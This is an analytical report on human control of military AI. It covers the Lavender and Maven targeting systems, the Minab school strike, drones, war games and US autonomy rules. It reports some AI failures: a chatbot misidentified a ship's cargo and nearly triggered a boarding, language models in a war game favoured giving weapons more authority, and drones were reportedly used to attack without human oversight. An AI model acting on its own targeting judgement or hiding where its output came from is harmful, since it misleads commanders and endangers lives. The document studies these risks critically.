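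Accidents involving ground-based air defences can be difficult to count at first. On 2 March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American fighters. Two days later, Swarajya's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Mistakenly Shot Down Three US F-15 Jets* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired the missiles. Anyone who had already attributed the losses to a ground-based system such as Patriot would probably have had to correct the count.

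To find out whether automatic modes cause more wrong shots than manual ones, researchers would need to know how long crews spent in each mode, how many friendly and hostile tracks they saw, and how many engagements they stopped. They would also have to account for commanders choosing automatic modes when they expect a heavy attack, when mistakes are likely in any mode.

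## AI targeting systems and drones in operations since 2023

Air defence crews often have a minute or less to decide, because a missile may be on its way. The best-known AI systems in the wars in Gaza and Iran mostly help to choose targets for planned strikes, where the attacker usually sets the timetable and people should have more time to check. It is hard to establish how much checking they do, because armies publish little about it and most of the detail comes from unnamed officers and officials talking to journalists.

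### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found about 90 per cent of them correct. After that, the officers said, the army let them treat the list almost as if people had drawn it up. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

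The army denied much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's claims that the human reviewers were a "rubber stamp" and that the error rate was up to 10 per cent.

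Both sides agree that analysts use a system, but they disagree about what it produces and how people check it. Both accounts of the checking could be partly true, because an order may require an independent examination that officers skip when they are busy. If the army released its approval records, they could show how long the checks took.

If the officers are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were not militants. Confirming that a target is a man removes any woman marked by mistake and rejects almost no correct target, because the groups' fighters are men. But it leaves every wrongly marked man on the list, including men who share a name with a militant or have been given a militant's old phone. An officer with 20 seconds could refuse any target, but had only enough time and information to check whether the target was a man.

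Lavender was also adjustable, though apparently not by the officer checking its targets. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of targets depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Lowering the threshold adds the people against whom the evidence is weakest, so an error rate measured at one threshold does not hold at a lower one. If a lower threshold added 10,000 names and 30 per cent of them were wrong, the overall error rate would rise from 10 to about 14 per cent. Whoever sets the threshold makes a large part of the military judgement by deciding how many wrongly marked people are acceptable for each militant found. An officer looking at a single name may not know that the threshold has changed.

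### Maven and the pace of strikes on Iran

The American equivalent is better documented. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, began with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that Maven's first chief wanted a project that could demonstrate the future of war. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies. The system's display is a digital map that combines more than 160 intelligence feeds. Manson compared it to Google Earth in an NPR interview reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*.

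The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) counts 13,500 American strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to showing it on a map.

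The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but analysts may have had longer than that to check each one, because planners can prepare targets long before a war and many people can work in parallel. In one eight-hour shift, 125 analysts could check 1,000 targets, with one analyst spending an hour on each.

Much of Maven's appeal is that it needs fewer people. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, did targeting work comparable to that of a cell of roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people made that many decisions, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The staffing figure of 20 comes from exercises and the hourly rate was a goal, and staffing in the Iran war may have been quite different.

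Maven is a decision support system, so a person still formally makes the decision. Little is public about whether a commander can limit what it does, for instance by having analysts build the case for targets near homes by hand. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. One of these former officials, Steven Feldstein, said the military was using the systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

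Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after the AI was introduced. This is a reason to doubt that AI targeting will spare civilians by making strikes more precise, as its supporters often hope. It is weak evidence that AI caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

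### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to the Californian broadcaster KEYT.

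Satellite images provide the firmest public evidence about how the school strike happened. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), published within a week, found that the strike had also hit other buildings near the school. This suggested a precision attack on the neighbouring military complex, based on outdated information. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, so anyone with internet access could have seen signs of a school about nine years before the strike.

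Unnamed sources supply most of the rest:

- **Responsibility.** President Trump first blamed Iran. Two American officials described a preliminary military finding that the United States had carried out the strike, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).
- **Coordinates.** US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. That comes from one person familiar with the preliminary findings, in Ynetnews' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*.
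- **Warnings.** The Pentagon's software for developing targets had built-in alerts to check old intelligence again. Three people told CNN that officials repeatedly ignored such warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The Pentagon has not released its official findings, which could confirm or correct these accounts. It gave the inquiry to a general outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent (2026). An official told CNN that the findings had been delayed since then by the need to look further into failures that went back years. More than 120 days after the strike, AP (2026), which had reconstructed it, noted that the administration had neither directly accepted blame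 nor formally released any findings. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October.

### What part AI played at Minab

Officials have given journalists different accounts of AI's role. In March, they told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which probably reflected a common human error. The newspaper added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

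In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the administration, summarises the investigation as finding that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. The headline overstates AI's role, which the article lists as one cause among several. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was an opinion rather than a finding.

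The March and September accounts conflict less than they appear to. The school had separate entrances before Project Maven existed, so the record was probably wrong before any AI used it. Maven could then have recommended the site because the record described a naval base. On that reading, people made the original error, and the software quickly passed it on to others who had less time, or fewer colleagues, to catch it. Whether AI made the strike more likely depends on whether analysts working without it would have looked at a recent picture of the site. The public reports don't settle this, but the inquiry may.

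If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, the software at Minab flagged old data and people went ahead anyway. That would also cast doubt on the view that better displays will fix such mistakes, even though the Gettysburg's shooting down of an American jet seemed to show that crews needed to see when the inputs behind an identification had failed.

How such an alert works matters as much as its wording. If officials can ignore it, the target stays on the list when nobody acts, as in veto mode. A rule closer to consent mode would take the target off the list until someone recorded a fresh check. These checks need not take long. If, for example, 400 of the first day's 1,000 targets had old data and comparing each with a recent image took 15 minutes, the whole job would take 100 hours, or about one shift for 13 analysts. Strikes on some military targets would have come a little later, but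 the planners, unlike a Patriot crew, faced no incoming missile that ruled out a delay.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and increased its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir has changed its software to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, as Keating reports from Bloomberg. By November the company was making civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

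A second automatic check could help a good deal if it compares each record with new images, which software can do for thousands of sites, but it will help much less if it only rereads the same outdated record. The second check may also weaken the human check further, because analysts who know that software has already screened for old data have less reason to look for it themselves.

### The Chinese ship

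A false report about a Chinese ship shows that AI can mislead a military even at a low level of automation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN exclusive by Lillis and Cohen (2026), describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the Iran war. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

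Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, retells the story in steps:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.
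4. The report circulated, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
5. Officials took a closer look at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

One source said the episode "almost started a war". CNN had four unnamed sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Pentagon did not answer CNN either. The outline is plausible, but no official has publicly confirmed it.

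It is less clear how the officials found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a Special Operations Command analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. This is probably a misreading of CNN's report, since the same Jerusalem Post article also says the analyst used the chatbot. Nobody has said publicly what made the officials look again. It may have been a routine check, or someone may have hesitated because boarding a Chinese ship was so dangerous.

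On the ten-level scale, the chatbot only offered advice, since it had no weapon and could not initiate any action. The third step probably caused much of the harm, because putting the answer into the usual format removed the signs that it came from a chatbot. Officers who might have doubted a chatbot had less reason to doubt what looked like an ordinary report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

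Most research on transparency tests the display shown to the software's user. In this case, the people preparing to board the ship never used the chatbot, so a better display would not have helped them. They needed the report itself to show which claims came from a language model and which documents supported those claims. According to CNN, different parts of the military use different tools and safety procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying AI output.

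The time needed to prepare to board a ship probably helped too, because it let somebody reread the evidence. If the same false report had put the ship on a list of 1,000 targets for the next day, somebody might have reread the evidence only after the missile hit. Near misses are also more likely to become known than mistakes nobody noticed, so one caught error is weak evidence of how often such checks succeed.

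*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress, two days before CNN's story appeared, that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. That is sensible, but the people acting on the ship report first needed to know that a machine had made a recommendation.

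### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Some small attack drones in Ukraine let the operator change the level of automation during a flight. The operator normally flies the drone by watching video from its camera. Near the target, the radio link often fails because of jamming, or because the drone drops behind trees and buildings. With terminal guidance, the operator marks a target on the screen and the software steers the drone towards it, so the attack can continue without the link.

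| Stage | Who steers | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | The operator | Choose another target or turn away |
| Target marked, link working | The software | Watch, correct or abort, if the design allows it |
| Target marked, link lost | The software | Nothing |

The operator hands over one task, on one target, for a short time. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. This limited handover is one of the simplest forms of adaptable automation in use, and operators who have to fly through jamming have a strong reason to choose it.

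In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to around 70 or 80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, an attacker needs an average of 1.3 drones per hit, down from about seven. These figures are estimates from combat, not results from a controlled trial. Operators may also use autonomous navigation mostly on targets that are easy to follow, which would make it look more effective than it is.

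Hit rates do not measure whether the drones hit the right targets. If a civilian car passes in front of a marked truck, the software may start following the car. An operator with a working link can see that and turn the drone away. When jamming, the main reason for having the guidance, cuts the link, the operator can no longer see the error or correct it. The crew's key decision therefore comes before it marks the target, when it needs to know what the target is, who is near it and whether anyone is likely to cross the drone's path in the next 18 seconds.

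Soldiers have long accepted missiles that guide themselves after a gunner locks on to a tank. Software that also finds the target is a larger change. The makers of Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told New Scientist in 2023 that it could recognise 64 types of Russian military object, and that Ukraine had used it on a small scale to attack without human oversight. The company had a commercial interest in making that claim. If it is accurate, the operator of such a drone approves an area and a type of target instead of a particular vehicle, and has to judge in advance how well the software can tell that type from everything else in the area.

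Better guidance cannot correct a bad choice of target, whether a drone operator picks the target on a screen or a planner takes it from a database. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Air forces are also developing uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. This is close to the delegation that Miller and Parasuraman had in mind, since the pilot gives the aircraft a task and its software works out the flying. Three trials show different parts of the idea:

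- **Flying.** In September 2023 AI flew the X-62A, a modified American F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, and the US research agency DARPA said that they never had to during the dogfights.
- **Directing.** In October 2025 the pilot of an F-22 used a tablet to command an MQ-20 drone in flight over Nevada, according to its maker, General Atomics.
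- **Firing.** In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. Its maker, Boeing, said that a crewed fighter supplied targeting data, and that operators on a radar aircraft authorised the shot.

The Australian trial in effect used consent mode for the weapon and much more automation for the flying, which shows that the arrangement is technically possible. But the accounts come from manufacturers and government agencies, and describe planned demonstrations in which everyone knew what the target was. They don't cover how much the control added to the crew's workload, how often people lost track of what an aircraft was doing, or whether they would have noticed if it had picked the wrong target.

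Who gives the approval also matters. The MQ-28's supervisors sat at consoles in a large aircraft and did not have to fly it, but the F-22 has one seat, so its pilot has to watch the tablet while flying. In the MIT simulation, operators whose only task was to supervise four drones often failed to notice when one needed attention. A pilot who receives requests to fire from four aircraft while evading a missile may ignore them or approve them all unread. A commander who expects this could switch the aircraft to veto mode before take-off, but a pilot too busy to answer a request will probably also be too busy to stop a shot.

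## Surveys and war games with officers and the public

Reports from real operations rarely record what officers wanted the machine to do or how often they refused its advice. Researchers can ask about preferences in surveys and observe behavior in simulated tasks and crises. American officers generally say they trust AI more when people keep some control over it, but this doesn't mean they would control it well.

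### What officers say they trust

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes an experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Some officers read about an imaginary military AI that made battlefield decisions, and others about one that made strategic decisions about a whole war, with either people or a machine overseeing it. A baseline group was not told what the AI decided or who oversaw it. Officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

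Trust was 18.8 per cent below the baseline for strategic AI under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent below it under human oversight. Of the four combinations, officers most supported battlefield AI under machine oversight, although they supported it more than they trusted it. Lushenko concludes that officers consistently prefer human control, but the support ratings don't fit that conclusion well.

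Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that they do not trust. In the US Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss this gap between acceptance and trust, which Lushenko attributes to senior leaders promoting AI as decisive. Another, simpler explanation is that an officer might support a missile defence that fails one time in five because the alternative is no defence at all.

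The podcast also covers a survey of cadets by Lushenko and Sparrow. Lushenko concludes from it that cadets can be trained to trust and support battlefield AI that directs soldiers. But a survey of attitudes cannot show what training would change. Sparrow also warns that people can be used to a technology without understanding it.

A more detailed experiment, which Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, also ran at the two war colleges in October 2023, asked officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated nine scenarios. The scenarios randomly combined nine features, including the technology's purpose and precision, how far people controlled it, and how many civilians died. The ratings ran from strong distrust to strong trust, rescaled here from 0 to 1:

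| Feature of the scenario | Average trust |
|---|---|
| People and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Officers preferred shared control to both full autonomy and manual operation. But full autonomy scored only about a third of a point lower than shared control on the original five-point scale, and was still above the midpoint. Trust fell more than three times as much between the fewest and the most civilian deaths as it did between shared control and full autonomy. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the purpose was to carry out strikes.

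These ratings are a limited guide to what a commander would choose. The officers knew how many civilians had died, which nobody knows when setting a level of automation before a battle. "Shared control" could mean consent mode or veto mode, so the survey cannot show whether officers care what happens when nobody responds. The scenarios also describe a technology used by forces in the field, although Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions.

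The public seems to want similar things. According to Lushenko's review of earlier surveys, public support for military AI rises with accuracy and falls as machines get more control. In research by Rosendorf and colleagues, a tendency to hit the wrong target reduced Americans' approval of fully autonomous weapons the most.

### Following and refusing advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task to see what people do when a machine disagrees with them. The countries were Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

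Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Supposedly, the adviser either had completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it.

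Horowitz and Kahn examined how the rate at which people changed their answers varied with their background in AI, using an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

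The fall to 16 per cent is the least certain part of the curve, because few people scored near the top of the index. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment also measured participants' existing knowledge and did not teach them anything, so it cannot show that a short course on AI would make officers rely on it more, or that a longer one would correct this.

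Participants who changed their answers were not necessarily showing automation bias. They had identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable for them to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. The researchers had decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the untested one.

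A better measure of judgement is whether people changed their answers in the right direction. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased. This is more useful evidence for the value of knowing about AI than the curve is.

Three years after the original survey, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university:

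| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| General trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Agree minus disagree that AI is more accurate than people | −7 points | +27 points |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of easier AI-advised trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, share of trials with wrong advice, adjusted for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |

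The last two rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public sample. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as having passed extensive tests, but the description made little difference to the public sample.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were all American and took part in 2025, when AI was much more familiar than in 2022. They were also better at identifying aircraft, although the adjusted figures account for practice scores.

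How often the cadets refused good advice is less clear. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. However, only about half of the advice was correct, so 44.4 per cent of all trials would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes trials in which participants had already given the right answer and kept it.

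This matters because someone who ignores all advice will never follow wrong advice. Overall, the cadets changed their answers less often than the public, so some of their advantage may come from sticking to their first answer. To find out whether they were more discerning, the researchers would need to count how often the cadets kept a wrong answer after receiving correct advice.

### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

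In the aircraft task, people responded to one recommendation at a time. A war game can have them decide beforehand how much authority a weapon should have. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a war game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, who played senior officials advising the US president.

The game is set in 2026. Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to an American aircraft carrier and its escorts, and have fired on a helicopter. Crews are overworked, and the fleet's existing defences respond too slowly. The commander wants permission to use a new AI defence system that has never been used in a crisis. According to the game's briefing, running the system without human decisions improves combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 per cent.

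Teams could recommend one or more of several orders. Three of these divided control of the weapons differently:

- AI chooses the targets and fires.
- AI chooses the targets and a person decides whether to fire.
- A person does both.

Other orders included firing at nearby Chinese vessels, or holding fire unless attacked. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

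The briefing gave the AI's accuracy at assessing threats in testing as 70 to 85 per cent for some teams and 95 to 99 per cent for others. It also gave teams different descriptions of how well the crew had trained with the system. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on what the human teams recommended.

That result is surprising, because the less accurate system would misjudge 15 to 30 of every 100 threats, and the better one only one to five. In Lushenko's survey, by contrast, precision clearly affected officers' trust. People may say that accuracy matters and then give it less weight when ships are in danger. But the war game was also much less sensitive than the survey. If half the teams were given each accuracy figure, the game could easily have missed a difference of 30 percentage points in how often the two groups chose an option.

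In the second part of the game, the president uses the AI system regardless of the teams' advice, and it kills Chinese militia members. The teams must then plan a response to China. Their choices depended on whether China appeared to want to take control of Taiwan or to calm the situation. The game did not test whether the teams would take authority away from the weapon once it began to make mistakes.

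Lamparth and colleagues gave the same game to three of OpenAI's language models, each simulating whole teams of players. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let AI choose targets while a person controlled the firing. GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4o to let AI do both.

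The simulated players also rarely disagreed with each other. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. A researcher who used these models in place of real commanders would therefore have learned little about how commanders differ. All three models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The results still show why a staff should be careful about asking a language model how much authority to give a weapon, since the answer may depend on the model.

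### Supporting human control and exercising it

Survey answers don't show whether an officer would catch a system's mistakes. Suppose two officers both say in a survey that a person must approve every strike, but one checks each recommendation against other evidence and stops six out of ten mistakes, while the other approves everything. Human control works only in the first officer's case. To tell them apart, a researcher has to give them wrong recommendations and see what they do, as in the laboratory experiments on displays.

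General attitudes are a poor substitute for such a test. The cadets and the public trusted AI almost equally on average, yet the cadets followed wrong advice much less often. The groups differed on whether AI is more accurate than people, so a specific question may be more informative than a general one about trust. But within Kahn and colleagues' combined sample, people's overall attitude to AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

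Officers may also want human control so that someone is accountable. One officer in Lushenko's survey wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from "strike systems without a human to hold accountable". A person who approves a strike can answer for it afterwards, even if they had little chance of noticing an error. This is a serious argument for human control, and evidence that people are poor at checking machines does not refute it.

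Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues for human control from experience. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a battle in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. The platoon had been fighting for 20 hours. Intercepted enemy radio messages indicated that fighters were closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the soldiers to fire, but they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and Ramos immediately told the commander that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it.

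Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining sensor data and pointing out contradictions, but he opposes letting it decide whether to kill in close ground combat. A soldier may have to judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that this takes an understanding of context and intent that AI lacks. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings, such as the open ocean.

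The account is good evidence of how such a decision can feel to the person making it, but one engagement cannot show how often officers judge correctly or whether a machine would have done better. There was no autonomous weapon to compare with, and the mistake was human. Ramos also wrote about the engagement 17 years later, in an article arguing for human judgement.

The episode shows that several reports can agree and still be wrong. If three independent reports are each four times as likely when the enemy is present as when it is not, together they multiply the odds that the enemy is there by 64. But if the radio messages led the snipers and the machine-gun team to expect an enemy, their reports may have added much less. The reports Ramos describes all agreed, so software that looked for contradictions would have needed another source, such as the exact positions of friendly troops, to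 find one.

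## What military rules require of control and transparency

Military weapons have to meet written rules on whether users can change or stop what a system does, and whether they can understand it. American, British and NATO rules require some control and some transparency, but mostly leave officials to decide how much is enough.

### The American directive

The best-known rules are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon may select and attack targets without supervision if senior officials have approved the design. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure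 ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, therefore overstate the directive when they describe it as requiring human oversight of autonomous weapons.

The directive's classes of weapon roughly match the modes of automation:

| What the weapon does | Class | Closest mode | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only targets that an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | Consent mode | No |
| Selects and attacks targets, but an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Veto mode | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
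| Selects and attacks targets without supervision | Autonomous | Automatic | Yes, except for some non-lethal weapons |

An operator can select a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group, such as a certain formation of tanks rather than a model of tank. By this definition, a drone that homes in on a vehicle its operator has marked is semi-autonomous, but a drone sent to find any of 64 types of Russian equipment is autonomous.

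Where a review is necessary, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The main exception is for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to counter manually. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis seem to fit this exception, so weapons like those in the Patriot shootdowns would need no senior review, although the directive's rules on testing and displays still apply to them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

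Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through a review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems.

### Changing or stopping what a weapon does

The directive requires displays to give trained operators clear procedures "to activate and deactivate system functions". An on-off switch would meet this requirement. The directive does not require designers to offer intermediate levels of automation, or separate levels for each task or class of target, so Patriot's mostly all-or-nothing automatic mode could comply.

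The directive also limits how far a commander can raise the level of automation. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous, even if its crew never leaves consent mode. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without the senior review. For example, a captain could let a ship fire automatically at incoming missiles, but could not use the same mode against trucks along the coast without new approval. This limit resembles the upper bound in TNO's working agreements, except that officials in Washington set it.

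Adaptable automation also makes a weapon harder to test. Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, the Pentagon's testing office can order more tests for each new "operating state". A change in how the weapon moves between states may mean testing the whole system again. A system with five tasks and four levels of automation for each has 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations of levels, and more than a million possible switches between them. Testers would group most of these together, but designers still have a good reason to offer commanders a few tested combinations instead of complete freedom.

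The directive is clearer about what happens when a weapon reaches its limits. The weapon must complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions, or else end the attack or get further instructions. A weapon that has lost contact may not exceed those limits because it receives no reply, as the ground vehicle did in the story by Hepworth and colleagues. The requirement protects people only if someone set sensible limits beforehand.

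### Understanding what it does

Displays must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will, and must give "transparent feedback on system status". Such displays might have prevented the confusion over Patriot's "ready" order and the unnoticed IFF failure on the Gettysburg.

The directive is less definite about a system's reasons. The system's technologies and data sources must be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must also be able to audit and explain them. Those people could be engineers or lawyers who never see the weapon in action. In the SAT model's terms, the directive clearly entitles operators to level 1, which covers what the system is doing. The case for also showing them its reasons and predictions rests on a more general requirement that displays support "informed and appropriate decisions". The armed services must also train operators and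 commanders to understand what a system can and cannot do.

### Software that only recommends targets

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and any system that is not a weapon system. Targeting software at a headquarters can fall under the last exclusion, because it produces a list or a recommendation and a person then orders a strike with a separate weapon. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that identify targets, draw an operator's attention to them or rank them. The directive could therefore cover an algorithm in a missile launcher but not the same algorithm on an analyst's computer.

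If the directive does not cover Maven, the directive's rules on displays did not apply to the software that reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target. Such software still has to comply with the Pentagon's general AI principles, which call for traceable methods and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Those principles are much less specific than the directive about what a user must see.

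One argument for keeping the directive narrow is that other policies already cover what it leaves out. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive and co-wrote the aircraft identification study, made this argument about cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The same argument could apply to targeting software, which operates within rules on intelligence and the law of war. But those rules mostly govern the people who approve a strike, and somebody also has to be responsible for whether the software gives them a fair chance of noticing a mistake.

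### The 2026 order and the defence bill

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that AI systems in service should be "robust, steerable, controllable", but the memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A new version of the directive could change any of the requirements above, so the 2023 wording is a better guide to long-standing policy than to the rules future weapons will have to meet.

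In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee added its own framework to its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spell out more of what it involves. Systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
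- include a way to intervene or end the action
- have fail-safe mechanisms that make manual control possible
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets.

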